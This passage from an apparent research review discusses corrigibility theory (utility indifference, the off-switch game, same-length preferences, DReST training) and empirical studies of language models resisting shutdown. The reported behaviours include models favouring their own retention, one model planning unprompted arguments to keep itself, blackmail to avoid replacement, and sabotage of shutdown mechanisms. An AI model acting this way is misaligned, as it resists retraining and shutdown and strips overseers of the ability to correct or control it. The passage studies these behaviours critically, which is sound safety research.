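A fixed reward for shutting down would be simpler, but Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) show in *Corrigibility* that a designer would have to set it precisely. In their model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button and the fixed reward if somebody does and it shuts down. They prove that the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely if the reward is too low, or more likely if it is too high.

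Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of work, the agent can change that chance to 0.1 or to 0.9. Its options are worth

- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × payment
- make a press less likely: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × payment
- make a press more likely: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × payment

The agent leaves the button alone only if the payment is between 7.75 and 10.25. If influencing the programmers costs 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025.

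If the reward for shutting down is above the range, the agent seeks shutdown, much as AIXI does when its rewards are negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that such an agent shuts down immediately if it can, which makes it safe in one respect but useless. Worse, Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that wants to be off but cannot press the button itself might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

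Armstrong's term avoids the need to guess the payment, because it recalculates the balance point for every history.

### What the indifferent agent plans for

The correction has a side effect. If h is the chance of a stop, a plan is now worth

(1 − h) × U(runs) + h × U(runs) = U(runs).

The chance of a stop no longer affects the agent's choice, so it picks the plan that would be best if it were sure to keep running. Thornley criticizes both Armstrong's design and a later one by Holtman for this. Suppose the operator will switch the program off tonight with probability 0.99, and the program can either gain 3 now or start a job that yields 10 tomorrow if it is still running. An ordinary program compares 3 with an expected value of 0.1 and takes the 3. The indifferent program compares 3 with 10 and starts the job, even if it correctly predicts that it will almost certainly be switched off before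 the job yields anything. If the correction also covered power failures, the program in the repair example would plan as if the hazard were 0 and skip the repair.

For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues wanted more from a "corrigible" agent, their term for one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an agent should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new system it builds should also obey shutdown commands. The researchers knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

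Another failure, which Soares and colleagues call "managing the news", depends on when the designer computes the correction. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether tomorrow's work is worth 3 or 0, and the correction for each plan is an average over all the cases in which nobody presses the button. If the program does not interfere, the work is worth 1.5 on average. But if it can arrange in advance for a press whenever the toss makes the work worth 0, only the cases worth 3 remain in the average, and the plan scores 3. Computing a separate correction for each result of the toss removes this incentive. Armstrong's formula does this, provided the coin lands before the stop is decided.

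Armstrong preferred to let a physically random event, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether the system stops. If the system became certain that it would stop, U(runs) would be an average over worlds with zero probability, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. He also warned that a system able to rewrite its utility function might keep the correction but defeat its purpose, for instance by placing more value on betrayal in situations that the correction does not cover. A later explanatory page on LessWrong, also titled *Utility indifference*, describes one version of the correcting term as flawed. That version subtracts the value of the best result the agent could get after a press, which can give a maximiser a reason to reduce that value.

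### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues published in 2017, the agent is unsure whether its planned action is good. It therefore treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence that its estimate of G(on) was too high.

Suppose an agent is considering an act that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human can always tell good acts from bad ones, proposing the act has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good act and stops the bad one. That is 4 more than the agent could expect without the human's knowledge, so it has a reason to keep the off switch working.

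Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

| Human's error rate | Act at once | Defer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | defer |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | act |

More generally, if the agent thinks the act is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better than acting only if

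e < 1 − p.

The agent defers to the human as long as it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the act is to be bad. An agent that is 95 per cent sure the act is good will defer only to a human who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing from deferring even to a perfect human, and it will act if there is any chance that the human is wrong.

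An agent that is 99 per cent sure of itself treats a worried operator as a likely source of error, even if the agent is badly mistaken. Learning can also weaken the reason to defer, because an agent that has learned a lot about what people want has less to learn from a human's decision. This is harmless if it has learned the right things.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a related objection to agents that are uncertain about their goals. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by voicing dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. If the agent were unsure which drugs satisfy people most, it would try to find out. But uncertainty makes an agent defer only on the questions its designers left open, so it would still resist people who wanted to switch it off to stop it from drugging them. They object to the goal itself, which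 the agent does not doubt.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's design keeps the agent's estimates unchanged but stops it from using s′ − s. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning the same number of steps before shutdown. He counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it always picks X, and as lacking a preference if it picks between them at random.

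A chess program trained in this way would always pick a ten-step run with 8 wins over a ten-step run with 6. Between a ten-step run with 8 wins and a five-step run, it would pick at random, whether the five-step run brought 3 wins, 4 or 400. The design thus avoids the narrow range in Soares and colleagues' model, where improving one option slightly was enough to make the agent prefer it.

An agent that picked at random between allowing a shutdown and resisting it would still sometimes resist. Thornley replies that a competent agent never chooses a length outright. It should give every length some probability whatever it does, because no evidence could change its mind about a length it had given a probability of exactly zero. It therefore chooses between gambles over the same set of lengths. Thornley compares these gambles to a prize wheel in an ice cream shop. Someone with no preference among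 the flavours on the wheel will not pay a dollar to make one of them more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference among lengths will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. Thornley proves this from the same-length condition and a few others that he expects competent agents to meet, and calls the result Neutrality.

With some further conditions, he derives a complete rule for choosing. Let u(X | l) be the expected utility of plan X if the run turns out to have length l. The two kinds of agent score the plan as follows:

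- ordinary agent: Σ P(l | X) × u(X | l)
- same-length agent: Σ u(X | l)

Both sums are over all possible lengths. The second leaves out the probability of each length, so the agent ignores any effect its plan has on how long it will run.

Take the usual one-step repair to the power supply, and suppose that a power failure counts as a shutdown:

| Steps before shutdown | Earnings without repair | Earnings with repair |
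|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 |

For any given run length, the repair lowers the program's earnings by one unit. The program therefore does not repair, even though it can correctly predict that repairing would raise its expected earnings from 10 to 18. All of that gain comes from making long runs more likely, which its rule does not count.

A designer may want a robot to look after itself and still accept an order to stop. Thornley allows for this by defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a power failure happens within a run instead of ending it. If the program's model has the signal arriving after 20 steps whatever the program does, its expected reward is 8.78 without the repair and 11.21 with it, so it makes the repair. In Thornley's own example, a rubbish-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic for the same reason.

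The agent can also invest for the future. Suppose it can earn 1 now, or invest and earn 3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the 1 is worth 1 whether shutdown comes before or after the next step, while investing is worth 0 if shutdown comes before and 3 if it comes after. Adding the two cases gives 2 for taking the 1 and 3 for investing, so the agent invests. A designer who expects early shutdowns can give the early case more weight. If it counts three times as much, the totals become 4 and 3, and the agent takes the 1. An agent with Armstrong's correction plans as if it were certain to keep running, whereas this agent plans as if its chances of running were fixed at values the designer chose.

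### Training with a penalty for repetition

Ordinary rewards would teach an agent to prefer whichever length pays best. The method for training same-length agents, called DReST, has the agent repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. In attempt number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the largest total it could collect at the current length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, because the best result at any length is then worth 1. The factor in front penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9, two lengths and two long runs already completed, a third long run earns 0.9 of its normal reward and a short run earns 1.11 of it. Since the agent cannot remember what it chose before, it does best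 by choosing each length half the time and collecting all it can at that length.

Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), tested the method on simple agents that each learned a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. "Usefulness" is the average share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the episode length it chose. "Neutrality" measures how evenly the agent chose between episode lengths, from 0 for always picking the same one to 1 for an even split between two. The table compares DReST agents with agents trained on plain coin rewards, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C.

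| Algorithm | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | coins | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | coins | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful than the agents trained on coins. The agents trained on coins did better on the training grids but worse on new ones, so the random choices may have kept the DReST agents from memorising particular grids.

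The theory predicts that agents that learn to pick run lengths at random will also refuse to give anything up for a longer run. In a first test, Cullen and colleagues gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, 100 scenarios in which it could gain reward by influencing a human overseer. The model did so in 91 per cent of them after ordinary training and in 47 per cent after DReST training.

A later account of the project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, covers two larger models and 500 new prompts. In each prompt, as in the repair example, influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every fixed length.

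| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-8B | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The models were trained only on choices between outcomes that were certain, so they did generalize to some extent to choices with probabilities. But they still influenced shutdown with a probability of 0.2 to 0.3, whereas a neutral agent's probability would be 0. Control prompts also suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this gave a better score at every length, as the theory predicts. Llama remained reluctant even then, so it may have learned to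 avoid that kind of option in general. An operator might welcome such reluctance, but it is weaker evidence for the theory.

### Objections to same-length agents

An agent that ignores its effect on its own survival can be reckless. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can make $1 for its user by honest work or $2 by stealing, and will make another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 0.99 chance of still running after honest work and a 0.01 chance after a theft, so the expected value is $100 for honest work and $3 for stealing. But stealing pays $1 more whether the agent runs for one step or two, so the same-length agent steals. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let its owners shut it down and retrain it to assign a penalty to stealing. This works for a $2 theft, but it is less reassuring if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

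Thorstad compares the agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be richer without paying. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. He also points out that the loss of performance has no upper limit. A neutral agent in a grid would still choose the short run half the time even if the long run offered a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, since an agent can get full marks for collecting one coin in a short run. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent would be to resist shutdown, and Thorstad doubts that it would be likely.

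The agent's score can also favour resistance if the length of a run is evidence about something else, such as the agent's power. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips makes 1 in the first step if it allows shutdown, and 2 more if it runs for a second step. Resisting uses up the first step. If the agent would still make 2 in the second, resisting is worse at both lengths, because it makes 0 instead of 1 in a one-step run and 2 instead of 3 in a two-step run. But the agent might reason that if it resisted and was still running, it must be powerful enough to make 10. Adding the results for the two lengths then gives 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put in almost no effort and would almost certainly fail to prevent shutdown. He also expects this kind of evidence to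 matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is.

Same-length agents share some of the indifferent agent's weaknesses. They can gain by managing the news, although Thornley calculates that they would not do so if the arrangements required a modest sacrifice. The condition also does not guarantee that every system they build will accept shutdown, as one of the researchers concedes in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. But exact copies would inherit the condition, and a neutral agent would not make extra sacrifices to hide what it was building.

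### Existential indifference

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that misalignment grows out of a system's interest in its own continuation, and that designers should build systems without that interest. The formal definition compares two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is running. The agent is existentially indifferent if

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

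for every such pair, where U is its utility and G measures how far it has achieved its goal.

The chess program already meets this condition. It values only wins, so U and G are the same number, but it still guards its cable. The definition rules out terminal value for running, but not instrumental value. Mao accepts this consequence. In Mao's main example, a system whose goal is to preserve human knowledge supports its replacement by a better one, but may resist a shutdown it considers unjustified.

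A second part of the proposal is meant to block the instrumental route by barring the agent from using "I continue to exist" as a variable in planning. The rule is absolute, so that no argument about the goal can outweigh it.

To test the rule, suppose the chess program predicts tomorrow's wins from several variables, including whether it is running and whether its socket has power. The designer deletes the variable for whether it is running. The program still predicts 10 wins on days when the socket has power and none on other days, and it still predicts that guarding the cable raises the chance of power from 0.5 to 0.9. Guarding the cable gains 4 expected wins and loses 2, as before, so the program still plans to guard it despite having no variable for its own existence.

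Mao recognises that survival could return under names such as "task continuity" or "operational integrity". One remedy Mao considers is to bar every variable that depends on whether the agent is running, whatever its name. But tomorrow's chess wins also depend on this, falling from 10 to 0 if the agent isn't running, so the rule would bar the goal itself. It would also bar the trees that the planter has yet to plant. The rule would allow only goals that somebody else would achieve equally well, and an agent with such a goal already had no reason to protect itself.

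A designer could instead keep all the variables and have the planner assume that its actions never change how long it runs. The program could then predict its wins, and its plans would still gain nothing from guarding the cable. This comes close to Thornley's rule and would make the program reckless in the same way. It would also conflict with Mao's example of the knowledge-preserving system, which has to compare a future in which it runs with one in which a successor does.

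Mao also suggests rewarding a system for being easy to replace and for helping with its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues' second theorem applies to any such reward, because the system gains by causing a shutdown nobody wanted if the reward is too large.

The evidence so far is about what models write. Mao scored 600 texts from six language models for features such as references to the writer's own future. Further training on 500 artificial examples shifted all five measures in the intended direction. But a system can write calmly about its own end while its planner still assumes the system will keep running, just as Barnett's printing program could output a statement of lasting identity that its plan never used. Mao calls this possibility "suppressed teleological frustration" but did not test whether the retrained model was any less likely to resist shutdown.

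## What experiments with grid worlds and language models show

Mao's evidence came from what models write, but to learn whether an agent's belief about its own persistence changes what it does, an experimenter has to look at its decisions. In a grid world, a small artificial map of squares that an agent moves through, the experimenter writes the agent's goal and can check a test against it. Nobody writes a language model's goals by hand, so experimenters change what the model reads or learns about its own future and see whether its choices change.

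### A detector for survival as an end

In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Christopher Altman tests a method for distinguishing the two kinds of agent defined earlier, one that values running as an end and one that values it only as a means to reward. Both kinds of agent move around a 10-by-10 map with a goal square and a shutdown trap. A record of each run lists seven features for each of 100 steps, including the agent's position, its reward and whether it is still running.

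Altman feeds these records to a quantum Boltzmann machine, a small network simulated on an ordinary computer. Its "visible" units hold the recorded features, and its "hidden" units learn to summarise them. He splits the eight hidden units into two halves and calculates the entropy of one half, which measures how unpredictable its state is. He expects the records of an agent that values survival for its own sake to produce a stronger link between the two halves, and he takes higher entropy as a sign of that link.

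Altman reports perfectly separating the kinds of agent, with 30 runs of each, by combining the entropy with three other measures and two filters. The average entropies differed by 0.381, though a rerun under nominally the same settings gave a gap of 0.577. The gap vanished in a one-dimensional corridor. The detector also did worse on agents designed to fool it. It wrongly flagged a high-entropy control agent 40 per cent of the time, and agents that mimicked the survival-seeker 40 to 75 per cent of the time. Altman also built agents that mixed the two goals, and their average entropy rose from about 0.60 to 0.84 as the weight on survival increased. But the groups overlapped heavily, with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 0.43 within each group.

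The network's energy function raises a more basic problem. For recorded features v, it is

H(v) = − Σⱼ aⱼ(v)·hⱼ − Γ · Σⱼ σⱼˣ

Here hⱼ is the state of hidden unit j, and aⱼ(v) is how strongly the features push that unit towards one of its two states. The term with σⱼˣ lets the unit mix its two states, with strength Γ. Every term contains just one hidden unit. A link between two units would need a term containing both, such as hⱼ·hₖ, and there is none. The network's state ρ is proportional to e^(−βH), where β is a constant, and it therefore splits into one factor per unit:

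ρ(v) = ρ₁(v) ⊗ ρ₂(v) ⊗ … ⊗ ρ₈(v).

The symbol ⊗ combines independent units, so for every agent the coupling between the two halves is exactly zero once the features are fixed. The entropy of one half is the sum of the entropies of its four units, and it cannot measure this coupling.

The total entropy rises when the features push the units less. With Altman's settings (Γ = 0.5 and β = 1) and unit states of +1 and −1, four units have a total entropy of 2.33 if the features do not push them at all, and 1.27 if each push has strength 1. The reported gap may therefore reflect only where the agents went and what they collected there. One of the reported failures is also puzzling. With more than ten hidden units, Altman switches to an approximation and the entropy drops to zero, but the units are independent in the formula, so a program can calculate each one separately without approximating.

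Even a network with coupling terms would have only the recorded runs as input. Two agents with identical records would get identical scores whatever their goals, so the method can't distinguish agents that behave the same, though Altman built it to do that. A tester would learn more by giving the agents a choice where the two objectives favor different options, like the earlier choice between plans X and Y.

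### One decision in two roles

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with a choice of roughly this kind. A company is considering replacing its AI system with another. Each of 1,000 scenarios gives both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the new system is better on average by up to 5 percentage points. The model judges every scenario twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement.

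A company can have good reasons to keep a slightly worse system, since switching costs money and may go wrong, but those reasons are the same whichever system gives the advice. Migliarini and colleagues define the self-preservation rate as the share of scenarios in which a model advises keeping the old system when told it is that system, and advises replacing the old system when told it is the new one. A model whose advice depended only on the scores would have a rate of 0, and one that tossed a coin each time would have a rate of 25 per cent.

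The rates of the 23 models ranged from 3.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast that answers without extended reasoning, meaning that it does not write out its thinking first. Thirteen models had rates above 40 per cent. For some models, Migliarini and colleagues also give the full breakdown of answers, whose figures differ slightly from the headline rates:

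| Model | Favours itself in both roles | Votes against itself in both roles | Replaces old system in both roles | Keeps it in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.0% | 0.0% | 22.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, no extended reasoning | 76.6% | 0.1% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | 0.9% | 41.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended reasoning | 33.2% | 1.0% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 23.7% | 66.3% | 6.3% |

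The models favoured themselves most when the scores were close and there was room to argue either way. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests. It then planned to "mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention", although none of these points appeared in the prompt.

To test whether this was ordinary caution about switching, the researchers had models judge the same pairs as outsiders. Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning agreed with its outside verdict more than 85 per cent of the time when it was cast as the proposed replacement, but only 32 per cent of the time when it was cast as the system in use. Caution would have affected the outside verdict too, so most of the inconsistency comes from being cast as the system facing replacement.

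The design does not show why that role matters. A lawyer who argues for whichever client hires them would score 100 per cent without caring whether either client survives. Some prompts ask whether the company should "retain your system and refuse the transition", and a model might well take that as a request to argue for its own side.

### Calling the successor a version of the same model

One of the researchers' changes to the prompt bears directly on the identity belief. They added that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one, meaning the same model after some further training. In Qwen3-30B, this cut the self-preservation rate from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent without extended reasoning, and from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent with it. They also tried several other additions:

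| Added to the prompt | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The company will put the question to the competitor too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

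The larger drop is less certain. Over repeated runs with the original prompt, the rate had a standard deviation of 1.9 points without extended reasoning and 14.9 points with it. The 8.7-point drop without extended reasoning is therefore more than four times the standard deviation, while the 16.5-point drop with it is only slightly larger than one standard deviation. Telling the reasoning version that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate almost as much. Migliarini and colleagues do not report how much the rate varied between runs with the altered prompts.

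The result fits the earlier account of copies and weights, in which a program gives way more readily to a system it counts as itself. But the added sentence could also have changed the model's other beliefs. A fine-tuned version is more likely than an unrelated model to share the old model's goals. It is also probably easier to install, which is a good reason for anyone to prefer it. Showing the sentence to the outside judge would have tested this last explanation, but the researchers report no such test. The rate also combines both roles, so it could have fallen because the old system gave way more often or because the new one promoted itself less.

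A similar pattern appeared when models judged real products, identified by name, using published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials. It accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Claude had the stronger results. The data can't show whether this comes from a sense of continuity or from a learned preference for Google's products.

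### What a low rate can hide

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less likely to recommend a system when it was that system. It advised keeping the old system in 10 per cent of scenarios when it was the old one and in 30 per cent when it was the new one, a 20-point difference in the opposite direction from the other models. The self-preservation rate does not count this difference, so the model looks almost perfectly impartial by that measure. Under its own name, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including GPT-5, which had a lower score on a test of difficult science questions. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that a low rate may reflect mere deference.

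A model might also give way because it recognises the test. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a rate of about 13 per cent, used phrases such as "conflict of interest" in 42.6 per cent of its outputs. The researchers altered the internal activity of two open models to suppress test awareness, which should have raised their rates if awareness was holding them down. The rate hardly moved in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B and fell from 33.2 to 22.4 per cent in Qwen3-30B with extended reasoning. Making the Llama model more aware of being tested lowered its rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. Awareness can therefore reduce the rate, but it does not seem to have reduced it much in these two models' main results. The researchers could not run this check on Haiku.

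### Which self a chatbot would preserve

The prompts in the two-role test tell the model which system it is, but in an ordinary conversation it is much less clear what a chatbot's "I" refers to. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains such remarks as role-play. A model that has learned to continue human writing will, when threatened, produce what a threatened character might say, and its training text includes many fictional machines that turn on people to save themselves.

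Shanahan and colleagues then asked what such a character would try to save, which might be the servers, the computation that serves all current users, the single instance in the current conversation, or a saved state that a new instance could load later. On their account, the model starts with a range of possible characters that have different theories of selfhood, and each thing it writes rules some of them out. They were mainly describing models before the training that turns them into assistants. They did not find role-play reassuring, since a character with access to email or a bank account can do real damage.

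Later evidence supports the view that prompts easily shape how models talk about self-preservation. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while constrained prompts reduced it in most. But the tests measured only what the models wrote about themselves.

Hao and Ho's more recent experiment, reported in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), measured choices. They fine-tuned several versions of each of five open models. They trained one version to identify with its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, and the others to identify with the running process, the whole model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short answers stating what it was, what would count as the same individual and when it would end. Another model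 checked that none of the answers expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve or decline proposals that met the operator's requirements equally well. One would end whatever the version identified with. Another would shut down its deployment, delete its weights there and hand its work to an identical deployment or an unrelated one. A third would make an extra copy that nobody needed.

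| Model identifies with | Change in refusals to end that thing | Approves identical substitute | Approves unrelated substitute | Approves extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (before training) | – | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% | 45% |
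| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The versions that identified with their weights usually accepted deletion if the same weights would keep running elsewhere, and usually refused if they would not. The versions that identified with the running process refused in both cases, since deletion would end the process either way. This result is better evidence about identity than the sentence about fine-tuning, because the training changed what the model identified with while the proposals stayed the same.

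Identity also affected how the versions designed a more capable successor. Before training, the models chose a successor that follows the operator in 96 per cent of answers. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41 to 46 per cent of answers, and made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often.

Hao and Ho's conclusion that self-propagation can arise with no goal at all, just from telling a model what it is, seems too strong. In the earlier formula, a weight on a future system changes a plan only if the program also values something that happens to that system. The training text defined what "I" referred to, so the tendency to protect it probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from the human writing that Shanahan and colleagues had in mind. The untrained models already approved an extra copy of themselves in 15 per cent of answers and a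 copy of an unrelated system in none. All the results are answers to hypothetical questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* and found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* and concluded that unclear instructions could explain the behaviour.

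In their version, the model works through maths problems by repeatedly running a command that fetches the next one, and must submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it learns that the next call will shut it down. If it obeys, it can't submit its answers. The researchers counted anything other than making that call at once as non-compliance, even a brief look around the file system. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

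| Condition | Complies at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after it submits its answers | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under the last three conditions. In the notation used for the chess program's power cable, clear priorities raise c, what the agent loses by resisting, because resisting now means breaking the most important instruction. Moving the shutdown to the end makes G(on) equal to G(off), since the work is already done. The last row is more informative because a model that placed much value on running for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, and it had no instruction to put shutdown first.

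Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out that the models have a mild preference for survival, outweighed by their obedience. They also found that in 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

In experiments at Anthropic, most models still used blackmail to avoid replacement when they had no explicit goal and had read that their replacement shared their priorities, so an unfinished task does not explain every result. Some distrusted that claim about their replacement, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenarios left harmful action as the only way for the model to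 preserve its goal, so they may have prompted problem-solving rather than self-preservation. It concludes that such studies cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers.

More recent models usually comply with a shutdown request if they can verify it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and tested the responses of seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. In a smaller test without signatures, Fable 5's failure rate on one set rose from 0 to 23 per cent, and Qwen 3.8 27B's rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent.

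When the researchers hid a false shutdown order in the data that a model was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. It is reasonable for a model to be suspicious of an unsigned request, so its belief about who is asking can produce what looks like resistance to shutdown, even if it has no belief about its own future.

The models' beliefs about their work also affected whether they complied. In all three sets of tasks, non-compliance was lowest when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. Like the chess program whose club is closed tomorrow, a model in this position can't advance its task by continuing to run. Many of the models that continued wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished, sometimes after verifying the signature. But these may not have been their real reasons, and on one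 set of tasks about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

### A lasting self or a goal for one session

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. In the critic's view, the model had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The critic held that clear instructions stopped the model from acting on that reasoning only because current models give instructions more weight.

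One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt its current task, from general instrumental convergence, in which training has made the model protect itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow kind explained everything they had observed. It worried him much less, because a designer who controls the goal in each session can add a rule that shutdown always takes priority.

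The critic thought a system without a lasting identity or a stable goal would be about as dangerous as one with both. If almost every goal is easier to achieve while the system is running, each new session can work this out even if it starts with no memory and a different goal, and all of them will resist shutdown. Instructions that rule out one unwanted method also leave others available, and the critic doubted that designers could list them all.

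The critic is right about identity. The inequality for the power cable includes the chance of running and the value of the outcome, but no term for a lasting self, so a program that exists for a single session can satisfy it. Such a program has no reason to resist shutdown once its task is complete, unless the task extends beyond the session. If its goal is to submit a set of answers worth 10, staying on adds at most 10 before submission and nothing afterwards. A goal of maximising a club's wins over the next ten years would give it a reason to protect its successors today, even if it does not count any of them as itself.

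The two explanations therefore make different predictions when no task is at stake. Gemini's full compliance after submitting its answers fits the narrow explanation. Hao and Ho's proposals also offered no benefit to any task, and the models chose according to whatever they had learned to call "I". The results from their untrained models are harder to interpret. These models declined to hand over to an identical deployment about half the time, but they accepted an unrelated deployment slightly more often than an identical one, which attachment to a lasting self would not predict. They may have been wary of approving a permanent deletion.

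A reader of the discussion suggested testing a goal that comes from fine-tuning, since an instruction in the prompt might not override it. One of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a related experiment in fine-tuning models to argue that their continued operation was worth preserving. Some models learned from answers in which the speaker had a personal stake in continuing. Others learned from answers that warned only of practical losses, such as unfinished work. In simulated conversations about shutdown and replacement, the models trained on answers with a personal stake showed the strongest self-preservation. In one of these conversations, a model serving as a university help-desk assistant scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it argued clearly for its own continuation.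 It did not refuse to be replaced or try to deceive anyone.
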